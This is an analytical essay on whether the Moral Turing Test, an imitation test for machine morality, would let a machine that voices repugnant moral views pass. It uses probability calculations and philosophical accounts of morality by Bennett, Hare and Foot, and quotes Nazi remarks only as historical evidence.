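# Does an imitation test for machine morality admit repugnant human moral views?

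## What is an imitation test for machine morality, and why was one proposed?

The Moral Turing Test is an imitation test for machines that deal with moral questions. A machine passes if judges do no better than chance at telling its moral answers from a human's. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed the test in 2000, in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent*. They modeled it on a game that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950 as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think.

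The test doesn't require a list of correct moral answers, because the only criterion is resemblance to a human. But some humans sincerely hold repugnant moral views, meaning views that most other people condemn as hateful or monstrous, such as the view that it is permissible to exterminate an ethnic group. A machine that voiced this view would resemble the people who hold it, and might pass for that reason.

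### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. Answering the question would have required a definition of "think", and if that definition had to follow ordinary usage, the question would be settled by something like a Gallup poll, which he considered absurd. In the game, a human interrogator exchanges written messages on almost any subject with a hidden computer and a hidden human, and has to work out which is which while the computer pretends to be human. Turing proposed that a computer that misleads interrogators often enough can think. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, stresses that Turing meant this as a sufficient condition and not as a definition, so a machine that does badly in the game may still be able to think.

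Turing did not say exactly how to score his test, and commentators still disagree about it. Some take the pass mark from his forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the computer after five minutes of questions. Others, Proudfoot reports, pass the machine if interrogators take it for the human more often than chance would predict. Still others compare the interrogator's errors with those made in a game in which a man pretends to be a woman. Allen, Varner and Zinser chose chance accuracy as the standard, which at least gives experimenters a definite figure.

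### The disagreement the test was meant to avoid

In the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Allen described himself as a philosopher of science and mind who had mostly worked on animal cognition. A leading AI researcher had listed topics on which philosophers could help, including how to make a machine behave ethically. Allen had just been invited to write for an AI journal, so he took the problem to Varner, an ethicist and colleague, who became a co-author. Allen's first idea was to ask whether a computer could carry out the procedures that ethical theories such as Kant's or Bentham's call for.

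That approach raises the question of which theory to use. A utilitarian holds that the right action is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, so a utilitarian engineer would want a machine that predicts the consequences of actions and adds them up. Kant judged an action by the principle behind it, which must be one that everybody could adopt. Allen and his co-authors, quoted in Stahl's *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004), wrote that on Kant's view a good artificial moral agent would need "certain specific cognitive processes" as part of its decision-making.

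The two engineers would also grade a finished machine differently. Suppose a hospital machine lies to a frightened patient, and the patient sleeps well and recovers. The utilitarian may well approve. The Kantian will object that lying is Kant's own example of a principle that defeats itself if everybody adopts it, since a lie works only where people expect the truth. Both have a complete record of what the machine did, so more data about its behavior would not narrow their disagreement. Looking back in the interview, Allen summed up the state of knowledge about what makes humans moral agents as "Lots of theories, no consensus."

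A second background dispute was about what it takes to be a moral agent. A moral agent is a being whose actions other people can assess as morally right or wrong; on many accounts, they can also hold it responsible for those actions. A murderer is a moral agent, unlike a flood. Stahl pointed out that people's answers to whether a computer could be one depend on their metaphysical convictions, and he did not expect a conclusive answer in the near future. In the meantime, researchers could test empirically whether a computer can display moral behavior similar to a human's.

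The test applies Turing's approach to morality instead of thinking. If people cannot agree on a standard, they can compare the machine with a person, whom everyone already treats as a moral agent, and see whether observers notice a difference. The way we judge people in everyday life gives this procedure some support. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), in *Issues in robot ethics seen through the lens of a moral Turing test*, observe that we call a woman generous because of how she acts, and that we have no more access to other people's inner states than to a robot's. They also note the standard reply, which goes back to Aristotle, that being good is different from merely acting well.

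### The first version: talking about morality

In the first version, judges question the hidden players as in Turing's game, but only about morality. If they cannot identify the machine with better than chance accuracy, it is a moral agent by this criterion. Stahl doubted that restricting the subject makes the test easier than Turing's, because nobody can discuss a moral situation competently without understanding it, and that may involve almost anything. He concluded that the two tests differ little, if at all.

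Suppose a woman finds a wallet full of cash, and the owner is rich and has treated her badly. Two respondents, one of them a machine, say whether she may keep the money. One writes, "No. It's his, even if he's a pig. I'd mail it back and leave my name off." The other writes, "She should return it. His wealth and his behavior toward her do not change who owns the money."

The judge reads the two answers and decides which is the machine's. The comparator is the human who wrote the other answer. (Jack Copeland, who edited a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, calls the corresponding player in the original game the "foil".) The experimenter draws comparators from a reference population, which might be students at one university, retired soldiers, or everyone in the world with an internet connection. Each choice gives the machine a different set of people to resemble, which matters little for a question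 about a wallet but a great deal for one about blasphemy.

A single judgment proves nothing, since a judge who flips a coin is right half the time. Suppose 200 judges each read one pair of answers. Guessing would produce about 100 correct identifications on average, and at least 113 less than 5% of the time. By the usual statistical convention, a machine that 113 or more judges identify has failed. With only 20 judges the threshold is 15, so the machine would pass even if 14 of them, or 70%, identified it. What counts as "better than chance" therefore depends partly on how many judges the experimenter can recruit, and a pass in a small study is weak evidence that people cannot tell the difference.

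### The second version: comparing actions

Stahl objects to the first version of the test because a computer might convince an observer that it can reason morally, but that would be little evidence that it acts morally. How much this matters depends partly on one's ethics. For a Kantian, the reasoning is central to the moral worth of an action. A classical utilitarian, as Gerdes and Øhrstrøm note, disregards intentions and reasons and looks at consequences, so a test based on conversation would examine the wrong thing. The first version was supposed to be neutral between such theories, but its reliance on conversation favors those that, like Kant's, give weight to reasoning.

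Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore described an alternative in which the judge reads about actions instead of holding a conversation. The judge sees paired descriptions of morally significant things that a human and a machine have actually done, after the experimenter has removed every detail that would reveal which is which. A description could include the fact that an agent noticed an overpayment and returned it, but not that the agent did so in four milliseconds. The machine fails if judges still identify it at a rate above chance.

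A machine can fail this version of the test by behaving better than the humans it is compared with. Suppose the humans return an overpayment in 70 cases out of 100 and the machine returns it every time. A judge who knows this can pick out the machine whenever only one of the two agents returns the money, and guess when both do. In 30 pairs out of 100, only the machine returns it, and the judge is right. In the other 70, the judge guesses and is right about 35 times. That makes about 65 correct out of 100, which is well above chance over a long run of pairs, so the machine fails.

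Now take a worse machine, which returns the money in only 40 cases out of 100. The judge reverses the rule and picks whichever agent kept the money. If the two agents' choices are independent, the human returns it and the machine keeps it in 42 pairs, and the judge is right. The opposite happens in 12, and the judge is wrong. The remaining 46 pairs are ties, worth about 23 correct guesses. The total is again 65. In general, if the machine does the right thing at rate *m* and the comparators at rate *h*, a judge who knows both rates will be right with probability

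1/2 + |*m* − *h*|/2.

This expression depends only on the distance between the machine and the humans, not on whether the machine is better or worse than they are.

### The third version: which respondent is less moral?

Allen, Varner and Zinser saw this and concluded that distinguishability was the wrong criterion, since a machine might be recognizable because it acts consistently better than a human in the same situation. Proudfoot's reading suggests that Turing could have accepted the problem, because he never claimed that every thinking machine would do well in his game. The problem is harder to accept in a test of morality, because engineers who wanted a machine to pass the second version would have a reason to build in some ordinary human dishonesty.

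In their third design, the comparative version, the judge instead says whether one of the two agents is less moral than the other, and the machine passes if it does not come out as the less moral one. Judges who think that people should return overpayments would now tell the two machines in the example apart. They would have no grounds for ranking the scrupulous machine below its comparators, but they would rank the other machine worse in 42 pairs and better in only 12.

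Gerdes and Øhrstrøm favor the comparative version because a machine that merely matched people would be just as fallible, and they think it reasonable to demand more of robots than of humans. They describe the aim as finding out which agent is "unfailingly more moral" across a set of situations. This standard is stricter than the original rule, under which a machine passes if it ties with its comparator.

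| Version | What the judge compares | The judge's decision | The machine fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Answers to moral questions | Which respondent is the machine | Judges identify it at above chance accuracy |
| Action | Anonymous descriptions of what each agent did | Which agent is the machine | Judges identify it at above chance accuracy |
| Comparative | The same descriptions | Whether one agent is less moral | Judges rate it the less moral one |

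A drawback of the comparative version is that judges must apply a moral standard to say which agent is less moral, although the test was meant to avoid choosing one. The choice now falls to the judges instead of the philosophers. Stahl notes that observers may disagree about what is moral, and therefore doubts that even a human could be sure of passing a moral Turing test. Counting the judges' verdicts also begins to resemble the opinion poll that Turing wanted to avoid.

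Allen and Wendell Wallach nevertheless returned to the idea in their 2009 book *Moral Machines*, as Beavers notes in *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism*. Allen's list of publications also includes a 2012 conference paper by the two of them about a robot that takes a moral Turing test. The first version of the test, which a machine passes by being taken for a human, raises the problem of repugnant views most directly.

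### What the bypass leaves out

Ethicists disagree less than their theories suggest. Allen himself says in the interview that philosophers are drawn to hard cases because these let them test theories against intuitions, but that a utilitarian, a Kantian, a Christian and a Buddhist can all agree that it is bad to stab the stranger in the next seat on the train. A test designed to get around the hard cases might have kept such shared judgments and failed any machine that departed from them.

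The first version of the test avoids disagreement about ethics by removing all moral standards from the scoring, including those that nearly everyone shares. A judge who reads an answer in favor of exterminating a minority may be appalled, and every ethicist the experimenter could consult may agree that the answer is monstrous, but the judge's only task is to say whether a human or a machine wrote it. The judge's horror affects the result only if it changes that guess, so the test cannot reject an answer for being hateful.

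## How could a machine with hateful moral views pass?

The objection to the first version of the test has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine passes if judges cannot tell its moral answers from a human's at better than chance accuracy, and nothing else about the answers counts.
2. Some humans sincerely hold repugnant moral views and state them when asked.
3. A machine can give the same answers as one of these people.
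4. Judges cannot tell two respondents apart if both give the same answers.
5. Therefore, a machine that voices repugnant views can pass.

The second premise is hard to dispute as a fact about people, although philosophers disagree about whether a hateful view counts as a moral view. The third premise requires only that the machine produce the right words. It also concerns a machine that states its hateful view openly, which is a separate problem from one that hides its aims behind decent answers.

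Some readings of the test conflict with the first premise. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm describe it as a test of whether a robot acts at least according to the ethical standards that people normally accept. A machine that defended extermination would fail by those standards, but judges in the first version don't have to apply any ethical standards. Estrada (2018), in *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots*, separates imitation from what Turing called "fair play" in a 1947 lecture. Under fair play, a machine passes if it meets the standards by which we judge a person at the same task. We condemn a neighbor who calls for extermination, so we could condemn the machine too. Estrada classes the Moral Turing Test as a test of imitation, and the original rule supports this.

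The argument has a gap between its third and fourth premises. By the third, some human shares the machine's view, but the judge compares the machine with one particular human, the comparator, who may well not share it. Whether the conclusion follows therefore depends on who the comparator is and how the judge decides.

### The best possible judge

Recent work on detecting AI-written text supplies the mathematics. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines two lotteries over all possible texts, one for humans and one for a machine. The judge sees a text, knows that either source is equally likely to have produced it, and knows exactly how often each source produces every text. The judge does best by always naming the source that produces the text more often. Mistakes then happen only when the less likely source wrote it. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*,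 gives the resulting accuracy as

accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2.

TV stands for total variation distance, which measures how far apart the two lotteries are. To calculate it, take each possible answer and find the difference between the machine's probability of giving it and a human's. Then add up these differences, ignoring their signs, and halve the total:

TV = 1/2 × Σ |P(machine gives *x*) − P(human gives *x*)|, summed over all possible answers *x*.

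If the machine and the humans give every answer equally often, TV is 0 and the best judge is right half the time. If they have no answer in common, TV is 1 and the best judge is always right. Between these extremes the two lotteries overlap, and Schnell stresses that no method of judging can remove the errors this causes. Real judges know far less about both sources than the best judge does, so the formula gives an upper limit on their accuracy.

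With only two possible answers, TV is the gap between the machine's rate and the human rate, and the formula becomes the one given earlier for returned overpayments. The Moral Turing Test shows the judge an answer from each source side by side, while Schnell's judge sees only one. This makes no difference to the best judge's accuracy when a question has two possible answers. When there are more, the second answer may help, so the best judge may do better than the formula indicates, unless TV is 0, in which case the judge can still only guess.

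### A view that one person in fifty holds

Suppose an experimenter asks whether it is permissible to exterminate a certain minority. In the reference population, 2% of people say yes and 98% say no. Everyone answers in a single word, so that the machine can't be identified by its writing style.

The first example is an extremist machine that always says yes. Its yes rate is 100% and the human rate is 2%, so TV is 0.98 and the best judge is right 99% of the time. Counting pairs gives the same figure. In 98 pairs out of 100, the comparator says no and the judge correctly picks the respondent who said yes. In the other two, both say yes, so the judge guesses and is right about once.

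If the experimenter instead picks a comparator who shares the view, both respondents say yes every time. TV is then 0 and the judge's accuracy falls to 50%, so the same machine passes.

If a share *p* of the reference population holds the view, the best judge catches the extremist machine with probability 1 − *p*/2. That probability is 85% if 30% of people hold the view and 70% if 60% do. Schnell points out that human writing has no single distribution that holds across contexts, since a schoolchild in an exam writes differently from a novelist on a fifteenth draft. The same is presumably true of moral answers.

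The pass mark also matters. If it is the 70% in Turing's forecast, a machine can pass with a TV of up to 0.4. In the population where 2% say yes, a machine could endorse extermination 42% of the time and still pass. The mark is within reach in short chats. Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023) report in *Human or Not?* that players of an online guessing game who were talking to a bot identified it only 60% of the time.

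A second machine, the mimic, copies the human mix of answers by saying yes at random 2% of the time. The total variation distance (TV) between its answers and those of a randomly drawn comparator is 0, so it passes even with a perfect judge and the strictest pass mark. Yet about two in every 100 judges will read an endorsement of extermination from it. The objection succeeds here without a specially chosen comparator, although the machine is hateful only as often as people are.

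A machine that exactly imitates a reference population with some hateful members must give some repugnant answers. For TV to be 0, it must give every answer exactly as often as that population does, including the answers that most of the population finds monstrous. Removing those answers would make the imitation worse.

In a long conversation, the machine must also be consistent. *A Turing Test* (2023) compared chatbots with tens of thousands of people in economic games. Mei, Xie and colleagues noted that most people supplied a single observation, so the human variation was between individuals, while the variation in a chatbot's choices came from asking the same chatbot repeatedly. A person who defends extermination at the start of a conversation will normally still defend it ten minutes later, but a mimic that drew a fresh answer each time would keep contradicting itself. To imitate individuals,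 it would have to draw one outlook at the start and stick to it. About 98 judges in 100 would then talk to a respondent who opposed extermination, and two would talk to one who consistently defended it under questioning.

### How a machine can be too decent to pass

A third machine, the decent one, always says no. It gives hateful answers 0% of the time, against 2% for the human comparator, so TV is 0.02 and the best judge is right 51% of the time. The judge beats chance by one percentage point because the comparator occasionally says yes, which reveals who the human is.

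This hardly matters on a single question. An experimenter would need about 15,000 separate judgments to have an 80% chance of showing that 51% is better than guessing, at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The decent machine would nearly always pass a study with 200 judges.

The judge becomes more accurate after seeing more answers. Suppose the judge reads 100 answers from the machine beside answers from 100 different people. The probability that none of those people says yes is 0.98^100, or about 13%. In the other 87% of cases, at least one person says yes, and the judge knows that the set containing a yes is the human one. The judge also guesses correctly in half of the 13%, so the overall accuracy is about 93%. With 200 answers it would be about 99%.

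This is an instance of a general result. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that if two sources differ at all, the total variation distance (TV) between sets of independent samples from them approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sets grow. The best judge compares how probable the whole set is under each source, so with enough samples it can detect even a small difference in moral outlook.

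The samples have to be independent, which is why the example uses 100 different people. If one comparator gave all 100 answers, and anyone who said yes once always said yes, 98 out of 100 comparators would never give a hateful answer. The best judge would then stay at 51% however long the questioning went on. A questionnaire on 100 different subjects would probably fall in between, depending on how strongly holding one hateful view predicts holding another.

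A machine can therefore fail for being too decent, like the machine that returned every overpayment. In a population where 60% of people say yes, the extremist machine imitates people better than the decent one does, because the best judge identifies the extremist from one answer only 70% of the time, compared with 80% for the decent machine.

Mei and colleagues found a milder form of this in real data. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They earn the most in total if both cooperate, but each can gain by defecting while the other cooperates. The human players, mostly college and high school students, cooperated in about 45% of first rounds, and GPT-4 did so in about 92%. By the formula, a judge who knew both rates could identify GPT-4 from one move about 73% of the time. In several other games, the chatbots never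 made the most selfish choice, such as keeping all the money, but a significant portion of people did, so a player who kept everything was certain to be human. The same calculation applies to views about extermination, although these are very different from generosity in a classroom game.

### Could a person say this, or would a person say this?

These accuracies assume a judge who knows how often people and the machine give each answer. A real judge has to use some simpler rule, and whether the extremist machine passes depends on which rule that is.

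Under one possible rule, the judge asks whether a person *could* say this. Any answer within the range of what people say is then human-passable, meaning that the judge would accept it as coming from a human. "Yes, it is permissible to exterminate them" qualifies, because some people believe it. Schnell's analysis gives this rule some support, because a judge can be certain that a machine wrote a text only if no human could have written it. But a judge who acts only on certainty will accept both answers in every pair and can only guess which one is the machine's, so the extremist machine passes whoever it is compared with.

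Another rule is to score an answer by how *likely* a person is to give it. Mei and colleagues did this by drawing one action from the chatbot and one from a random human, and counting as "more human" whichever was more common among people. Under this rule the extremist machine loses to almost every human it is compared with. The decent machine does slightly better than a real person, because it always gives the most common answer and so never loses.

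GPT-4 also did better than a random human under this rule, on average across the games. It did badly in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because most people defected. In that game, the human's move won about 50% of pairings, GPT-4's won about 4%, and the rest were ties. Mei and colleagues add that a judge who also knew the machine's habits could more easily catch a machine that always makes the most common human choice, because people's choices vary.

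For the question about extermination, with comparators drawn at random, the three ways of judging give these rates of correct identification:

| Machine | Judge asks whether a person could say it | Judge asks which answer is likelier from a person | Judge knows the habits of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist (always says yes) | 50% | 99% | 99% |
| Mimic (says yes 2% of the time) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
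| Decent (never says yes) | 50% | 49% | 51% |

Judging by likelihood stops the extremist machine from passing, but it also mistakes people who share the machine's view for machines. A judge who sees one respondent at a time and attributes every hateful answer to a machine will be wrong about only 2% of people, but will misjudge them every time. Garland examined this problem in universities, where software that flags essays as AI-written may repeatedly accuse the same honest students because their prose resembles a machine's. Garland shows that if a university allows no student more than a 1% risk of a false accusation, the software can catch at most 1% of machine-written essays plus the total variation distance between the machine's writing and that of the student who writes most like it.

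The extremist machine exactly matches someone in the human population. Suppose a judge keeps the risk of mistaking any individual person for a machine to 1% or less, including each advocate of extermination. That judge could then catch the extremist machine at most 1% of the time, and would almost be back to asking whether a person could say what the machine says.

Judging respondents one at a time also changes the odds. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, note that a judge who sees a human and a machine together can compare them and knows that exactly one is a machine. A judge who sees a single respondent has to rely on a mental model of people and may misjudge how common machines are. If the respondent is equally likely to be the extremist machine or a random person, there is about a 98% chance that a hateful answer comes from the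 machine. If only one respondent in 100 is the extremist machine, the chance drops to about 34%, because human advocates of extermination outnumber the machine by roughly two to one.

A judge who can choose the questions has a further advantage. Schnell describes the ideal interrogator as one who seeks the questions on which the two sources differ most and uses each answer to choose the next question. Imagine a machine that gives ordinary answers on 199 of 200 moral subjects and a hateful answer on the other. A judge who raises ten subjects at random will reach the hateful answer 5% of the time, and so will identify the machine only about 52% of the time. A judge who suspects the problem and asks about that subject directly will again identify the machine 99% of the time. A fixed questionnaire that omits the subject will never reveal the difference.

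Judges also have beliefs about machines, which can reverse the result. Jones and Bergen argue that a Turing test measures how closely a respondent fits the judge's expectations of people, or how far it departs from their expectations of AI. Some of their participants mistook ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for a human because it seemed sarcastic or rude. One explained, "I don't think AI would be so rude."

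Suppose a judge is convinced that no machine would endorse extermination, perhaps because every commercial chatbot the judge has used refuses to. This judge will take a hateful answer as proof of a human author. If the judge compares the extremist machine with a random comparator, the judge will pick the wrong respondent in 98 pairs out of 100 and guess in the other two, for an accuracy of 1%. The best judge would identify the same machine 99% of the time among the same people. ELIZA was rude, but participants still chose it over the real human in only 23% of games. Experiments are needed to find out how well judges do on moral questions.

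## Does a hateful moral view count as a moral view at all?

One could answer the objection by rejecting its second premise, that some people sincerely hold repugnant moral views. Perhaps a man who thinks it permissible to exterminate a minority has a hatred or a delusion rather than a moral view. A machine that repeated his words would then not be giving a moral answer, so it should not pass a test of moral answers that way.

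### Two opposites of "moral"

The reply that a hateful view isn't a moral view depends on an ambiguity, because "moral" has two opposites. A choice between tea and coffee is nonmoral because morality has nothing to do with it, while murder is immoral because it violates morality. Nothing can be both, since only something within the scope of morality can violate it. Someone who says of Nazi ideology "that isn't morality" probably means that it is monstrous, and it doesn't follow that the ideology is nonmoral.

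*The Definition of Morality*, Joshua and Bernard Gert's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates two senses of "morality". In the descriptive sense, a morality is a code of conduct that a society or group endorses, or that an individual accepts for their own behavior. In the normative sense, morality is the code that all rational people would endorse under specified conditions. Philosophers disagree about the conditions, and some deny that any such code exists. *Morality*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, draws a simpler distinction between what people judge to be good or bad and what actually is good or bad.

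An anthropologist who reports that a tribe's morality demands blood revenge is using "morality" in the descriptive sense. An outsider can accept such a report without accepting any claim about how to behave, as an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out. The current version compares morality with food. People eat some things that are neither digestible nor nutritious, so a list of what they regard as food has to include these, though a list of what they would regard as food if they were rational and fully informed might not.

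Even in the descriptive sense, not every code is a morality. Most societies distinguish morality from law and religion, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everything that any society regards as a morality includes some concern with avoiding harm to people. But a morality may protect only some people. If loyalty to the group matters most, members may see nothing immoral in a loyal act that seriously harms innocent outsiders. A code that permits genocide can likewise impose strict duties within the group and none toward the victims.

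### Himmler's conscience

In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) made a well-known argument that a Nazi can have a morality. By a "bad morality" he meant one whose principles he deeply disapproved of and expected his readers to disapprove of too. On his account, a person has a morality if he sincerely accepts a set of principles and believes that acting rightly means living up to them, which can be as hard with bad principles as with good ones.

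Bennett's main example of a bad morality in a man of power is Heinrich Himmler, who as head of the S.S. ran the Nazi concentration camps. Bennett starts with a speech in which Himmler told S.S. generals that he did not care whether other nations starved, except insofar as Germany needed them as slaves. This might be mere contempt, and Bennett asks whether it has a moral basis at all. He answers that Himmler spoke "the language of morality", and cites other remarks as evidence. Himmler praised his men for having seen hundreds of corpses and remained "decent fellows". He described himself as caught in "the old tragic conflict between will and obligation". When his physician, Kersten, protested at the suffering the extermination of the Jews would cause, Himmler replied that the soil needed cleansing before it could bear fruit, and added, "It will be a great burden for me to bear."

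Himmler's language alone is weak evidence of what he believed, because a commander has reason to tell killers that their work is noble even if he doesn't think so. His reply to Kersten is stronger evidence, because he wasn't trying to encourage subordinates. Bennett also mentions Himmler's nausea and stomach convulsions, which Kersten took as signs of an inner division. But the argument would hold even if Himmler was insincere, because it requires only that some people who do terrible things act on principles they accept, even when they suffer for it. Bennett thinks this must have been true of some of the Church officials who ordered the torture of heretics.

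Another of Bennett's examples, the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards, is easier to assess because he set out his reasoning. Edwards held that God justly condemns people to eternal torment, and Bennett considers his morality worse than Himmler's. Edwards argued that a punishment should be exactly as bad as the crime, and that a crime against God deserves infinite punishment because God is infinitely excellent, which makes the crime infinitely bad. Most people accept some version of the principle that punishment should fit the crime. A judge who read this argument in a Moral Turing Test might find the conclusion appalling, but would hardly doubt that the respondent was talking about morality.

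Bennett's title character, Huckleberry Finn from Mark Twain's novel, shows that a person can act against his own moral views. Huck helps Jim, a runaway slave, and feels guilty because he believes he is robbing Jim's owner. He sets out to report Jim, cannot bring himself to do it, and blames his own weakness. By every principle he knows, he should hand Jim over, and only his sympathy for a friend weighs against it. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, disputes the lessons that Bennett draws from the novel, but the case of Himmler doesn't depend on them.

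Huck would do badly in the conversation version of the test if judges were looking for decency, because he would say it is wrong to help a slave escape. But in the action version, the judge would read about someone who protected a fugitive from armed pursuers. Stahl worried about the opposite mismatch. *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* (Thomas and Hussain, 2023) illustrates it with a person who is good at saying that it is right to help others but never helps anyone.

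### The Nazi who would accept his own death

R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, proposed a stricter criterion in *Freedom and Reason* (1963). He placed two requirements on the form of moral judgments and none on their content. A moral judgment must be prescriptive, meaning that a person who sincerely judges that he ought to do something is committed to doing it if he can. It must also be universalizable, meaning that it applies to every relevantly similar case, whoever is in it. *Richard Hare*, an introduction to his work, gives the example of a promise. If it is wrong for me to break a promise to you, it is also wrong for you to break the same promise to me in exactly the same situation with our roles reversed.

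These requirements give Hare an argument against most extremists. Suppose someone says that all Jews ought to be killed:

1. His judgment has to cover every case of the same kind, including one in which he turns out to be Jewish himself.
2. If he sincerely makes the judgment, he must therefore accept that he should be killed in that case.
3. Most people would not accept this.
4. Someone who doesn't accept it must withdraw the judgment. He may still want the Jews dead, but he cannot consistently claim that they ought to die.

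The argument fails against a person who gives the unexpected answer at the third step, whom Hare called the fanatic. Philosophy Now's *RM Hare* describes him as a sincere Nazi who accepts that he too should be killed if he turned out to be Jewish. He is consistent and willing to bear the consequences, so by Hare's two requirements he is making a moral judgment.

Hare contrasted the fanatic with the nationalist in a 1966 lecture, which a New Zealand newspaper reported under the headline *Ideas Endangering Peace*. The nationalist thinks it right to pursue his own country's interests with complete disregard for those of other countries. He struggles to defend this view when asked what he would say if he had been born on the other side of the border, unless he treats some trivial difference between nations as important. The fanatic pursues an ideal at the expense of all other interests, including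 his own, so appealing to his interests does not move him.

Hare's criterion therefore excludes some hateful views, but only because the people who hold them are inconsistent. It denies that a bigot has a genuine moral judgment if he would beg for his life were he among those to be killed, but it accepts the judgment of a fanatic who would report for his own execution. This is an odd result for anyone who hoped a definition of morality would exclude the worst people, and Hare's critics used the fanatic against him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, posterity is unlikely to accept the logical validity of his theory. The fanatic still shows that someone can hold a monstrous view consistently and sincerely.

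Asking both respondents Hare's question in the Moral Turing Test would not settle much. A machine can produce the sentence "Then I should be killed too" without being a possible victim, and Hare's requirement concerns what a speaker sincerely accepts, which the interrogator cannot tell from the text.

### Why clasping one's hands is not a duty

Philippa Foot thought that formal accounts such as Hare's count too many views as moral. In an earlier article she had mocked them as a "private enterprise theory of moral criteria", because they let each person decide what counts as a moral consideration. Her reply in *Moral Beliefs* (1958–59) begins by discussing pride.

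To be proud, a person needs a suitable object for the feeling as well as the feeling itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) recounts the example of a gardener who believes that his pumpkin has won a prize. He can be proud of winning, but once he learns that someone else's pumpkin won, he can no longer intelligibly be proud of it. The thing he is proud of must also be some kind of achievement or advantage. Nobody can be proud of laying one hand on the other three times in an hour, unless a special background, such as recovery from a stroke, makes this difficult.

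Foot then considers a man who believes that people have a duty to clasp their hands three times in an hour. He does it himself and praises others who do it. He could satisfy both of Hare's requirements, since he follows the rule and applies it to everyone. Foot argues that this is not enough. The man cannot even regard the clasping as morally good unless he can point to some background that links it to human good or harm.

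Whether this limit also excludes the Nazi depends on what kind of link Foot requires. On a lenient reading, the speaker must be able to explain his rule in terms of what he *takes* to be good or bad for people. The Nazi can do that. Himmler talked about creating new life, and Nazi propaganda presented Jews as a danger to the health and survival of the German people. These claims were false and the conclusion was atrocious, but a listener can follow the connection the speaker asserts, whereas a listener can't tell what the hand-clasper's point is supposed to be.

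On a strict reading, the rule must *really* serve human good. The Nazi's code fails this condition, but so does every other mistaken moral belief. Suppose a father beats his son because he sincerely thinks that beatings build character. If they don't, then on the strict reading he was never making a moral judgment, and neither was anyone else who has been wrong about such a question. Moral error would be impossible, which can't be correct. The strict reading also fits badly with Foot's purpose. She was defending the objectivity of morality, and wanted facts about human life to count as evidence for or against moral judgments. Such facts can count against the Nazi only if he is making a claim about human good and harm. Her account is therefore better suited to showing that his moral view is wrong than to showing that he doesn't have one.

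Foot's limit might exclude one kind of extremist. Suppose a fanatic says that a minority must die, and his only reason is that the world ought not to contain them. He denies that they are dangerous or guilty, or that anyone, living or future, would be better off without them. His view would still meet Hare's requirements, but Foot could reasonably ask whether it is a moral view or an obsession. Advocates of extermination usually claim, however, that their victims threaten, corrupt or have wronged other people, and Foot's limit does not exclude those who offer such reasons.

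Some philosophers would place even fewer limits on what counts as a moral view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who argues that content alone does not distinguish moral judgments from other judgments. A person's upbringing could lead him to think it morally wrong for adult men to wear shorts. If that is a moral view, it is hard to see why the Nazi's view would not be one too.

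Midgley's *Is 'Moral' a Dirty Word?* discusses four possible marks of a moral view, which Geoffrey Warnock listed. Feelings such as guilt may surround the view, it may dominate a person's life, the person may apply it to everyone, or it may concern human interests. The fourth mark matters most. On Bennett's evidence, Himmler's views had at least the first two. The view of Hare's fanatic has the third by definition. A doctrine about who may live has the fourth, because it concerns human interests, although it gets them terribly wrong.

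### What a stricter definition would cost

One can still define morality so that the Nazi has none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Andrés Luco the proposal that a code is not a morality even in the descriptive sense if it has too few of the essential features of morality in the normative sense. Equal concern for everyone would be an obvious feature to require.

If a code must show equal concern for everyone to count as a morality, then slaveholding societies and most codes of honor fail along with the Nazis, and few societies in history have had a morality. If we exclude only the Nazi code, the definition seems to depend on how strongly we condemn a code, which brings back the contrast between moral and immoral. A philosopher who believes in objective moral truths can more simply say that the Nazis had a morality and that it was defective, without softening the condemnation.

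Even a stricter definition of morality would not save the first version of the test. Its opponents could reword their second premise to say that some humans sincerely give repugnant answers to moral questions, and the judge would still see the same words. To stop a machine from passing with such answers, the experimenter would have to exclude comparators who have no morality in the stricter sense and mark the machine down for sounding like them. Somebody would then have to decide which moral codes are good enough to count, a decision that Allen, Varner and Zinser had designed the test to avoid.

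### Testing for agency and testing for goodness

The extremist machine's answer is therefore moral in the descriptive sense but immoral in the normative sense. Whether it is a mistake to pass the machine depends on what the test is for.

One possible purpose of the test is to detect moral agents. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, treats the capacity to act wrongly and the capacity to be responsible as two separate kinds of moral agency, and an ordinary adult human has both. In one of Semler's examples, Tommy destroys Marvin's house. Suppose Tommy is a man who did it because he hates Marvin's ethnic group. We would blame him more, and we would still regard him as a moral agent. The Allied prosecutors at Nuremberg could prosecute leading Nazis only because they regarded them as moral agents. A test for moral agency that failed every hateful respondent would have wrongly excluded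 those defendants.

Another purpose of the test is to find out whether a machine is good, or at least behaves acceptably. For this purpose, a machine that recommends extermination should fail, no matter how human it sounds or whether it is an agent.

| Machine | Correct result in a test for moral agency | Correct result in a test for good conduct |
|---|---|---|
| A moral agent that behaves well | Pass | Pass |
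| A moral agent that behaves hatefully | Pass | Fail |
| A machine that behaves well but is not a moral agent | Fail | Pass |
| A machine that behaves hatefully and is not a moral agent | Fail | Fail |

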